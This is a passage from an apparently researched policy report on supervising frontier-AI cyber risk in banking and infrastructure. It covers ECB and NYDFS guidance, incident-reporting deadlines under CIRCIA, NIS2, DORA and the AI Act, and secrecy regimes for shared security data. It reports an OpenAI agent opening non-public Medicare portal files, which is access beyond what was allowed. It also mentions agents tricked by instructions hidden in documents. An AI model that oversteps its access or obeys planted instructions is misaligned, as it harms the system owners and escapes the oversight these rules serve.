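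The first results after the deadline were poor, but they are weak evidence about the plans. Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's yearly review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The ECB published the review on November 19, less than three weeks after the plans were due, so it could hardly capture any improvement they brought. The 92% figure also does not show how serious the deficiencies were.

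In December the ECB was preparing another letter, about encryption that quantum computers might one day break. БНТ's *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*, a Bulgarian report that cites the Financial Times, says the ECB will also ask banks how far they have got with their plans. Smaller institutions may face similar questions. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets are working with national supervisors to clarify what they expect of firms.

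### Access outside the United States

The ECB could order banks to prepare for Mythos but could not secure access to the model for them. Euro-area banks still lacked access in July, Canepa reported. The European Commission and finance ministers had asked Anthropic for access without success, according to CPO Magazine.

In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of negotiation, which White House restrictions on foreign access made harder. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, although it had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original model. Banks could benefit if ENISA finds flaws in software they share, but ENISA's access does not let a bank examine its own systems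 with Mythos.

Banks did have other tools. Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority found institutions already using AI, including frontier models, to look for weaknesses in their systems. The Commission was also planning guidance on how AI providers can grant access to European organisations, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. This guidance would make access easier to arrange but could not override an American export restriction.

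In Asia, access was the most visible issue. The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks* reported in May that Reuters expected Japan's three largest banks to get access to Mythos, which would have widened the gap with Europe. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which is a general cybersecurity agency and not a bank supervisor, issued an advisory on frontier models.

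### The Treasury's role and Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse, and gave it a share in running the early-access scheme. This suits banks better than it suits hospitals, utilities and telecoms companies, because the Treasury is already responsible for the banking sector. The department that runs the clearinghouse also houses one of the main bank examiners, the OCC, as an independent bureau.

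Participation in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse may not stay voluntary for banks. A legal analysis on Mondaq predicts that federal banking agencies may eventually regard participation, or at least attention to what Gold Eagle publishes, as part of sound risk management. Examiners already expect banks to patch promptly and manage their suppliers' risks. The analysis also suggests that future guidance from the agencies could mention the clearinghouse.

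This is a forecast by lawyers, not agency policy. The weaker version is more plausible, because an examiner will naturally ask why a bank missed a Gold Eagle warning about a serious flaw in widely used banking software. An examiner would find it harder to criticise a bank for refusing to submit its own flaws while officials have explained so little about how they will protect such reports. A bank might still submit them to stay on good terms with its examiner, in which case a count of participants would not show how many had really volunteered.

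### New York's advice on repair times

On May 21, 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services sent the institutions it regulates two letters about cyber threats. The department regulates more than 3,000 institutions, including banks, credit unions and insurers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One letter was about frontier models, and the other covered measures for any period of heightened threat.

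The department did not set a number of days for repairs. It told firms to reconsider how they judge the danger of known flaws and to review their timelines, so as to decide whether "accelerated detection and remediation processes are necessary". Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, already requires timely repairs, with priority for the flaws that pose the most risk. The law firm Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* matches each piece of advice to an existing duty:

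| Subject | Existing duty under Part 500 | Advice of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Repair them in good time, the riskiest first | Review whether detection and repair need to be faster |
| Suppliers | Keep written policies to protect data and systems that suppliers hold or can reach | Map dependencies and coordinate with critical suppliers |
| Software | Follow secure development standards and assess outside software | Consider extra tests and human review of code that AI wrote |
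| Monitoring | Watch for unauthorised access | Check that logs and alerts are good enough for heightened threats |

Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters* (2026) notes that both letters disclaim any new legal requirement. The advice still has force because another part of the regulation requires firms to update their risk assessments at least once a year and whenever a change in technology materially alters their cyber risk. The department has now told firms that it considers frontier models such a risk, so a firm that left its assessment unchanged would need a good reason.

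Sidley notes that the department has cited earlier letters of this kind in settlements with firms over breaches of Part 500. In *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether a firm's repair timelines are in writing, reflect the risk, and have become shorter. A bank that normally repairs serious flaws in 30 days could probably keep that limit for an isolated test system, but the limit would be much harder to defend for an internet-facing payment server.

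### Rules on model risk

Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans and detect fraud. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance asking banks to validate these models by having people independent of the builders check the design, the data and the results. The bank then watches for signs that the model no longer works. These checks are practical for a credit model that the bank built itself, but much harder for a large language model whose training data and internal workings belong to another company.

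Federal agencies revised the guidance in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. On November 4 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. Its 16 components include supplier risk, cybersecurity, testing, and extensions of the older rules on models. The OCC (2026) calls this technology "super intelligence", but the framework covers generative and agentic AI in everyday banking tasks such as fraud detection and customer service.

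Examiners are to look more closely at uses that could do more harm or that give the AI more freedom to act. An assistant that drafts internal notes would need little attention, while an agent that can send customers' money without approval would need tight permissions, records that let staff reconstruct what it did, and a way to stop it and reverse the damage.

The OCC's framework for examining banks' use of AI creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it (Sheppard, *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Law firms are nevertheless advising banks to prepare for it. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have a similar guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published the questions,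 documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Supervised attacks and sandboxes

Financial authorities in Europe can have testers attack a bank's live systems. The Bank of England introduced such a scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and DORA now requires the institutions that authorities select to take a similar test, normally every three years. The bank agrees the scope with the authority, and specialists study who might attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers for at least 12 weeks, and only a few of the bank's staff know about the test. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.

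These tests involve real systems and staff who are trying to catch the intruder, both of which the AI Security Institute's simulated networks lacked. If the testers used a frontier model, the results would show much better than a simulation whether AI could break into a particular bank. But the tests assess the bank rather than the model, so a good result is little evidence of how safe the model is elsewhere. A three-year interval between tests is also long, because a new model can change the threat within months.

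Sandboxes let a firm try out a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with limited data or few customers. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened one for generative AI in 2024, and the FCA runs programmes in which firms can test AI before or during its first use with customers. Supervisors can learn from these tests how a bank's chatbot or fraud detector fails before many customers depend on it. However, firms volunteer to take part and probably bring their more presentable projects.

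The FDIC is considering how ordinary examinations could allow such trials. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency is asking how examiners can tell unsafe use of a technology from a properly controlled experiment, and how it should assess patching and banks' responses to AI threats.

### Registers and direct oversight of suppliers

DORA requires financial institutions to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to supervisors, who can compare registers to find dependencies that banks share. For example, if 70 of 110 banks relied on the same AI service to check payments, each might consider its own contract safe, but supervisors could see that one failure would affect all 70. The registers are less useful when a bank buys software with a built-in AI feature, because the model's developer may be listed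 only as a subcontractor, or not at all if the feature supports no critical service.

CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that about one-fifth of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside suppliers. But the ECB also saw an advantage in large suppliers, which often have privileged access to the most capable models and know how to use them.

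Under DORA, the EU's financial authorities can also oversee a supplier directly if they designate it as critical. In deciding this, they consider how much financial institutions rely on the supplier and how easily those institutions could replace it. They can then demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that withholds information, but the supplier does not have to follow their recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service temporarily.

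The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Some AI developers are therefore under direct oversight, but as suppliers of cloud and other technology services to finance. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the authorities can examine how Amazon runs the service but have no similar power to examine how Anthropic trained the model. The authorities could add a specialised AI developer to a later list if enough banks came to depend on it for critical services.

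### What banks have that the grid lacks, and what supervisors still cannot see

Like bank supervisors, electricity regulators can audit and penalise the companies they oversee, but they mostly enforce written standards, which do not mention AI models. A bank examiner can object to a practice as unsafe even if no rule describes it, and so can raise a new danger before a standard covers it. Bank supervisors can also compare all the large banks at once and, in the EU, directly oversee some of their suppliers.

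The American part of this advantage may be shrinking. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank and escalate the criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She fears they will obstruct oversight of AI risks. Supporters of tighter limits can argue that examiners should concentrate on serious financial harm rather than paperwork. That is fair for minor faults, but examiners need to criticise a slow patching process before an attacker exploits it, even though it does no financial harm until then.

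The greater weakness is that supervisors mostly have power only over banks. In a June interview published by the ECB, one of its supervisors described the ECB's role as working with banks to make sure they manage outsourcing risks well. The bank has to learn about a model from its developer. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a lawyer's advice that contracts should require notice of important changes, such as a new underlying model, and give the bank a right to audit. JPMorgan Chase might get these terms from a large developer, but a community bank probably could not.

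Banks, like utilities, depend on their suppliers for patches. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Pressing 110 banks to install patches faster does little good if suppliers are late in writing them.

New York may become an exception, because amendments to its RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, give the Department of Financial Services power to make and enforce rules for large AI developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Once the act takes effect in 2027, the department would oversee both the banks that use a model and the company that makes it, so it could check the developer's account of its safeguards against what happened in the banks. However, its power over developers concerns how they manage their models' risks and does not by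 itself give banks early access to the models.

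## Legal duties to monitor AI systems and report incidents

As of December 2026, many operators in the United States and Europe must report serious computer incidents, but few have a specific legal duty to monitor their AI systems. The EU has adopted such duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, and they begin to apply on December 2, 2027. The United States has reporting deadlines for some sectors, including banking and electricity, but a reporting rule for all 16 critical-infrastructure sectors is awaiting publication.

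### The American reporting rule under review

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to define which organisations and incidents the deadlines cover, so operators have no duty under the law until a final rule takes effect.

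CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and was legally required to finish it within 18 months, by October 2025. It sent the final version to the White House for review a year late, on October 1, 2026. The review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026), and CISA does not appear to have published the final rule by early December. National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, but the article treats the proposed terms as final.

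CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, 2026). These include organisations in any of the 16 sectors that are larger than the federal small-business limit for their industry. Many smaller ones would also have to report, because CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) adds tests for particular sectors. These tests cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, hospitals with at least 100 beds, "critical access hospitals" (a category for small rural hospitals), and federally supervised banks of any size. The proposal would reach many operators that have too few staff to keep up with patches.

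Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) says the scope could change materially in the final rule. Companies objected to the number of organisations covered, the cost, and the overlap with other rules. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposal already allows a firm to report to another federal agency instead of CISA, but only if CISA has an agreement with that agency and receives similar information in time.

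Under the proposal, a firm has to report an incident only if the effect is substantial. Substantial effects include an interruption of the firm's services and a serious impact on the safety of its operational systems. Unauthorised access through a hacked cloud supplier also counts, even if nothing stops working.

The event must also endanger a computer system or its information "without lawful authority". An attack by a hacker who uses AI easily meets this condition. But if a utility lets an AI agent change settings on its network and the agent makes a mistake that cuts off customers, the mistake arguably falls outside the rule because the utility authorised the agent. A lawyer could reply that nobody authorised the harmful commands. The proposal covers substantial incidents "regardless of cause", which suggests a broad reading, but that phrase applies only if the event first qualifies as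 a cyber incident.

The answer is clearer if an outsider tricked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it read. The utility would then have to report the outage, because the outsider had no authority. The duty to report could therefore depend on why the agent acted, which the utility may not know for days.

The 72 hours start when the firm "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has happened. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that this belief requires some facts but not a finished investigation. The firm must then promptly send CISA any substantial new information until it tells the agency that the incident is over. If CISA suspects that a firm has failed to report, it could request information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Attorney General.

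### American deadlines already in force

Since 2022, banks have had to notify their main federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has happened. The rule covers actual harm to a system or its data that has disrupted the bank's business or is reasonably likely to. The harm doesn't have to come from unauthorized activity, so a bank would have to report a sufficiently damaging mistake by its own AI agent.

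Electricity companies must report sooner. They have one hour to send the Department of Energy an emergency form (OE-417) after certain events, including an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of customer demand for 15 minutes or more, whatever the cause. A NERC standard also gives companies one hour to report a cyber incident that compromises or disrupts important control systems of the main grid, but it concerns malicious acts and suspicious events. If an AI agent's mistake caused such a loss of demand, the company might therefore have to file an OE-417 but not a report under the NERC standard.

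Pipelines and railways have their own reporting rules. Water utilities have no comparable nationwide deadline, so CIRCIA would change more for them than for banks. For now, CISA encourages water utilities to report voluntarily.

### High-risk AI in European infrastructure

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example. The introduction also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so a model that looks for malware on a utility's network would not count as high-risk on this ground.

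It is less clear how the Act treats an AI agent that runs equipment from day to day. The introduction describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high fits that description, but an agent that schedules the pumps may not, even though its mistakes could be as dangerous. The definition in the body of the Act is wider because it includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

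Banking and payments are not on the infrastructure list. The Act classifies some banking uses, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy, as high-risk for other reasons, but an agent that routes payments would normally not be high-risk.

An operator is usually a deployer under the Act, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company that puts the system on the market is the provider. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people with enough training and authority to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

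Article 26 (European Union, 2024) also requires a deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, to stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first and then the authority. A water company that has to stop using a pressure monitor needs another way to watch the pressure, so it would have to plan for manual operation in advance.

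The provider can be a different company from the one that trained the model. If a maker of control equipment builds a pump controller around OpenAI's model and sells it under its own name, the water company reports to the equipment maker. The operator can also become the provider, for instance by giving a general-purpose AI system a high-risk task such as shutting off electricity in an emergency. It would then take on the provider's much heavier duties, including reporting to the authority.

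The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

The word "irreversible" could exclude many power cuts, because staff often restore the supply within hours. A reversible disruption might still qualify as a serious incident if it seriously harmed health, property or the environment, but the provider would then have up to 15 days to report it, or ten if someone died. Under this article, providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. An operator that built its own system might therefore make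 most of its reports under cybersecurity law.

Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private firms that provide public services normally have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 exempts the infrastructure systems described above. A power company, for example, would not have to assess beforehand whether an emergency system would cut off poorer districts more often than others. A bank that uses AI to score customers' creditworthiness would still have to do an assessment.

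### The delay to December 2027

These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for infrastructure systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement as the most consequential change. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial guide to the amendments, the reason given was that technical standards and the bodies that certify systems were not ready.

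The guide lists 11 changes, none of them to the deployer's duties in Article 26, the exemption in Article 27 or incident reporting in Article 73. This suggests the 2024 wording of those articles is unchanged, although only the official text can confirm this. The duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect until the rules for classifying those systems apply.

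One amendment might narrow the range of systems covered. Under it, AI used solely for purposes such as automation, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The guide describes this as a change for regulated products, such as machinery, so it may not affect the separate list for infrastructure. A model that forecasts demand to save fuel would probably not be covered either way.

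The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. Under the 2024 text, most systems already in use when the duties begin stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A private utility that installs a system in 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply, even without a redesign.

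### European deadlines for cyber incidents

Operators in the EU already have to report serious cyber incidents under NIS2, the network-security directive. It covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. The directive takes effect through national laws, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

An organisation has to report a significant incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption to its services, serious financial loss to itself or considerable harm to others. After becoming aware of the incident, it has 24 hours to send the national authority or response team an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice with a first assessment. A final report is due within a month of the fuller notice. The early warning can be short, but must indicate whether the organisation suspects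 a malicious act.

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, whether or not anyone acted without authority. An outage caused by the operator's own AI agent can therefore count as an incident, although the directive has no special rules for AI.

Banks and most other financial firms report under DORA instead. A bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

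A bank may classify an incident as major because of a malicious intrusion, or because a failure in a critical service crosses at least two thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients and more than two hours of downtime. A failure at a bank with many customers could cross both of these thresholds before engineers find the cause.

### One faulty agent under seven rules

Suppose an operator allows an AI agent to change settings on its network. At 9 a.m. on a Monday the agent misreads a maintenance request and sends the wrong commands, and 200,000 customers lose service. Staff notice at once, stop the agent and restore the service by noon. At 1 p.m. managers decide that the incident is serious enough to report. At 3 p.m. engineers conclude that the agent probably caused it.

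The operator could be an electricity company that lost 400 megawatts of demand, or a bank whose customers could not make payments. The table applies each rule to the company it covers and assumes for the AI Act that the grid agent is high-risk. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, included for comparison, allows 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact on an essential service and 72 hours for less serious ones.

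| Rule and status in December 2026 | What starts the time limit | Who reports to whom | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity form (in force) | The loss of power | Electricity company to the Department of Energy | About 10 a.m. Monday |
| US bank rule (in force) | The bank's decision that the incident qualifies | Bank to its federal supervisor | 1 a.m. Wednesday |
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Reasonable belief that a reportable incident happened | Either company to CISA | 1 p.m. Thursday, if the mistake counts |
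| NIS2 (in force through national laws) | Awareness of a significant incident | Electricity company to the national authority or response team | 9 a.m. Tuesday, then 9 a.m. Thursday |
| DORA (in force) | Classification as a major incident | Bank to its financial supervisor | 5 p.m. Monday, then by 5 p.m. Thursday |
| AI Act (adopted, applies from December 2, 2027) | The provider learns of the incident | Provider to the market surveillance authority | 3 p.m. Wednesday, if the disruption is irreversible |
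| Australia (in force) | Awareness of a significant impact | Either company to the Australian Signals Directorate | 9 p.m. Monday, if the act was unauthorised |

The AI Act deadline assumes that the electricity company tells the provider at 3 p.m., as soon as it suspects the agent. Because staff restored the power in three hours, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible, so the two-day limit does not apply. If nobody was hurt and nothing was seriously damaged, the provider might not have to report the incident at all.

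The electricity company would have to file its first American report five hours before its engineers suspect the agent. The bank's first DORA notice is due two hours after they do, so the bank can mention the agent but will hardly have time to find out why it failed. The most useful information will therefore come in later reports.

If a hacker had hijacked the agent, CIRCIA and the Australian law would clearly apply. So authorities would hear about attacks more consistently than about mistakes, even if each cut off 200,000 customers.

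A company that operates in several countries may have to file some of these reports while it is still restoring service. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including NIS2 and DORA. This would avoid duplicate filing, but the reporting periods would still start at different times.

### Reports that leave out the model

CISA's proposed rule would require an operator to describe an incident in detail, listing the affected systems, dates, effects and defences, the methods used to carry it out, and anyone the operator believes responsible. The operator would not have to state whether AI was involved or which model it was.

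A model might appear in a report indirectly. If an attacker exploited a flaw in a product, the operator has to name the product and version, and that product could be an AI system. An operator might also list its own AI agent among the affected systems. But if the agent simply made a mistake, no attacker exploited a flaw, so the requirement to name the product and version does not apply. If a hacker used a model to plan the attack, the operator usually cannot tell which model it was.

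The form that CISA updated on November 9 has a similar gap. According to MeriTalk, its questions cover malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. None of these obviously fits an incident in which a company's own AI agent misread a request. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the form now also uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. This should help CISA recognise when attackers used the same method on two victims, but an operator can describe every step of an intrusion in this vocabulary without mentioning AI.

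European rules require more detail about causes. The final report under NIS2 must give the likely root cause or type of threat, and DORA requires a root-cause analysis and a statement of whether the incident began at an outside supplier. An operator could meet either law's root-cause requirement by writing "software error". Reports under the AI Act should reveal more, because the provider has to identify its own system, but an equipment maker's report may not show whose model the system contains.

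When incident reports do not name the AI model involved, it is hard for officials to notice a fault that several operators share. Suppose 12 utilities report switching errors in the same month, and nine of them use the same version of one model. Without the model's name, officials may treat the errors as 12 unrelated failures, while other utilities continue to use the faulty version.

Operators could mostly only guess at answers to questions about an attacker's model, and every extra question takes time in an emergency. Both objections are weaker for a question about the operator's own AI, which the operator can answer from its records once the service is running again. CISA could add such a question without rewriting the rule, because the proposal lets it request further information through the reporting form. An operator could answer accurately only if it had recorded which version of the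 model was running and what instructions the model received.

### The Medicare portal and the duty to warn operators

All these rules assume that the organisation with the damaged system is the first to know, but a developer may find out first when its own agent gets into someone else's computers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

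OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to pass on the news, depending on which day in August the count starts. A reporting rule for operators would not have shortened that wait. If the agency behind the portal had not noticed the access itself, a time limit based on its awareness could not start until September 10, when OpenAI told it. Australia's infrastructure law puts the reporting duty on the organisation responsible for the affected system, so it would not require an outside developer to report.

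CIRCIA would have the same gap. The proposal covers companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government, which could include large AI developers. But a company would have to report only an incident that it "experiences". If a developer's agent entered a hospital's network, the developer might not have to report the incident it caused there, because it might not have experienced one itself.

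The AI Act would not have guaranteed a warning either. A provider that finds that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must inform the system's deployers. The Australian agency owned a system that the agent entered, and nothing suggests that the agency had deployed the agent. An operator can be harmed by a model it never bought, and then has no contract that entitles it to a warning.

Some laws do require developers to report incidents, but to public authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the office has had the power to demand information and impose fines since July 2026. The code of practice that OpenAI signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It is doubtful whether opening some files in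 Australia would qualify, and a report to the AI Office would not necessarily reach the Australian government.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The definition of such an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not cover the Medicare files.

A US banking rule is a closer model. It requires certain companies that provide services to banks to tell their customers as soon as possible about a computer incident that is likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. The operator gets the warning directly, but the rule covers only customers and only disruptions. It would not require a warning if someone opened confidential files without disrupting the service.

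A duty to warn any affected operator within 72 hours would have brought the Medicare notice forward by 7 to 37 days. It would not have shortened the one to three months before OpenAI knew of the access. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident can also give it a reason not to look too closely. To detect such access sooner, a developer has to record what its agents do on outside systems and check those records promptly, much as the AI Act will require European operators to monitor the high-risk systems they use.

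## Keeping the shared information secret and secure

Most of the information that would help officials and developers judge AI models in critical infrastructure would also help an attacker. American law protects much of what operators give to the government, but very little of what they give directly to developers. The table shows what information operators, developers, sector regulators and security agencies such as CISA and the NSA could share with each other.

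| Information | Sender | Recipient | Use | Harm if it leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of software and equipment | Operator | Sector regulator or CISA | Find out who uses a faulty product | Attackers learn which plants have a known flaw |
| Network plans | Operator | Testers or developer | Build a realistic test | Attackers see the routes to the controls and the most damaging targets |
| Unpatched flaws | Operator, developer or agency | Software maker or Gold Eagle | Write and rank repairs | Attackers can strike every user of the product |
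| Incident logs | Operator | CISA, sector regulator or information-sharing centre | Find the cause and warn others | Attackers learn which intrusions staff missed |
| Test results | Operator or government tester | Developer, regulator or other operators | Decide whether and how to use a model | Attackers learn how to make a model fail, or which one attacks best |
| Model behaviour in service | Operator | Developer or other operators | Correct repeated mistakes | Attackers provoke the same mistakes elsewhere |
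| Model access | Developer | Security agencies or trusted partners | Find flaws before release | Outsiders use or copy a powerful model |
| Threat warnings | Security agency | Operator | Prepare defences | Attackers learn that someone has noticed them |

Some of these exchanges happen already, but operators have no known regular channel for telling each other how a model behaves.

Some leaks stay dangerous longer than others. A software flaw is of little use to an attacker once every user has installed the patch, but a plan of the electricity grid can stay accurate for decades because companies seldom move substations.

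Records also do more harm when they leak together. Suppose a thief breaks into a database and steals a report of an unpatched flaw in a pump controller that 40 water utilities use. The thief still has to find out which utilities use it. If the database also holds the utilities' equipment lists, the thief can identify all 40.

### Protected critical-infrastructure information

The main American regime, created by a 2002 law, covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that operators give the government voluntarily and do not normally make public. The government calls this protected critical infrastructure information (PCII). In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security set up procedures for receiving and storing it, according to the Federal Register (2022), and CISA now runs the programme.

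The operator has to request protection in writing. CISA's programme office treats the submission as protected while checking it, and the operator has 30 days to correct any defect the office reports. After that the office may end the protection, according to the federal regulations reprinted on the website CustomsMobile.

An archived government page, *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, lists the protections an operator gains. The information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, and from similar state and local laws. It cannot be used in regulatory actions or civil lawsuits. Only government employees and contractors with suitable training, duties and a need to know may see it, and those outside the federal government must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The label reproduced in CISA's *Pipeline Cybersecurity Library* warns of criminal and administrative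 penalties for unauthorised release.

These protections apply to the submission, not the underlying facts. If a utility sends CISA a list of its obsolete controllers, a regulator that receives the list cannot use it for other regulatory purposes without written consent. But the regulator can still use its own powers to demand the same list from the utility.

PCII also excludes information that the government compels an operator to provide. CIRCIA, the incident-reporting law, will give compulsory reports a separate exemption from FOIA.

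PCII status may not protect a publicly owned operator's own records from disclosure. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), a California appeals court ordered a county to release its digital base map, even though the federal government had accepted the map as PCII. The court held that the bar on state and local disclosure covers material a local government receives from federal officials, not its own records. A town that runs its own water system may therefore have to rely on exemptions in state law to withhold its records.

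The rules on who may see PCII make it hard to share with developers and other operators. CISA can use PCII to write a general warning, but the warning must leave out proprietary details and anything that would identify the source.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Gold Eagle. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the launch lacked detail about protection, and officials do not appear to have said since whether reports to the clearinghouse count as PCII. In September, Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advised participants to check first whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, then close to expiry, covered what they shared. If it did not, they could look to the terms of any contract with Gold Eagle.

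### Energy plans, public records and clearances

Electricity companies have an additional protection. The Energy Department and the federal energy regulator (FERC) can restrict detailed engineering, design or vulnerability information about energy systems if it would help someone plan an attack. Such information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. The restriction lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it. An outsider with a good reason, such as a consultant studying a new power line, can ask FERC for access and sign a nondisclosure agreement. This makes the rules more useful for research than PCII, but each approved request creates another copy of the information.

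The energy rules protect information that the government holds. If a power company sends its network plan directly to an AI developer for building a test, the plan's secrecy depends on their contract, which a small utility may have little power to negotiate.

An operator with neither protection must rely on FOIA's general exemptions, mainly the one for confidential business information. The agency usually has to notify the operator before releasing such information, and the operator can object. But the operator has less certainty, because officials don't decide whether the exemption applies until someone requests the document.

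Classified information is harder for operators to use. The NSA's tests of frontier models are classified, so an operator's employee would need a security clearance to read the full results, and the government would have to agree to share them. CISA sponsors clearances for some staff at private operators, but the background check can take months and normally only US citizens qualify. Even with a clearance, the employee can read only the information they need, and only in an approved place.

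Classification can stop a warning from reaching the person who could act on it. A power company's cleared security chief might learn that foreign hackers are targeting a type of relay, but be unable to tell the uncleared technician who could disconnect it. Agencies often write an unclassified version of the warning that leaves out how they learned of the threat, but it may also omit details the technician needs.

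### Labels that limit onward sharing

Security teams and information-sharing centres label most of their unclassified warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the current version.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
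| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation and its clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

For example, WaterISAC, the water utilities' information-sharing centre, used TLP:CLEAR for *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, which contained only public news.

The labels are quick to use and require no government office, but they are a convention, not a law. Someone who ignores one may lose the sender's trust and future warnings but usually will not face a penalty. A label also does not override a public-records request.

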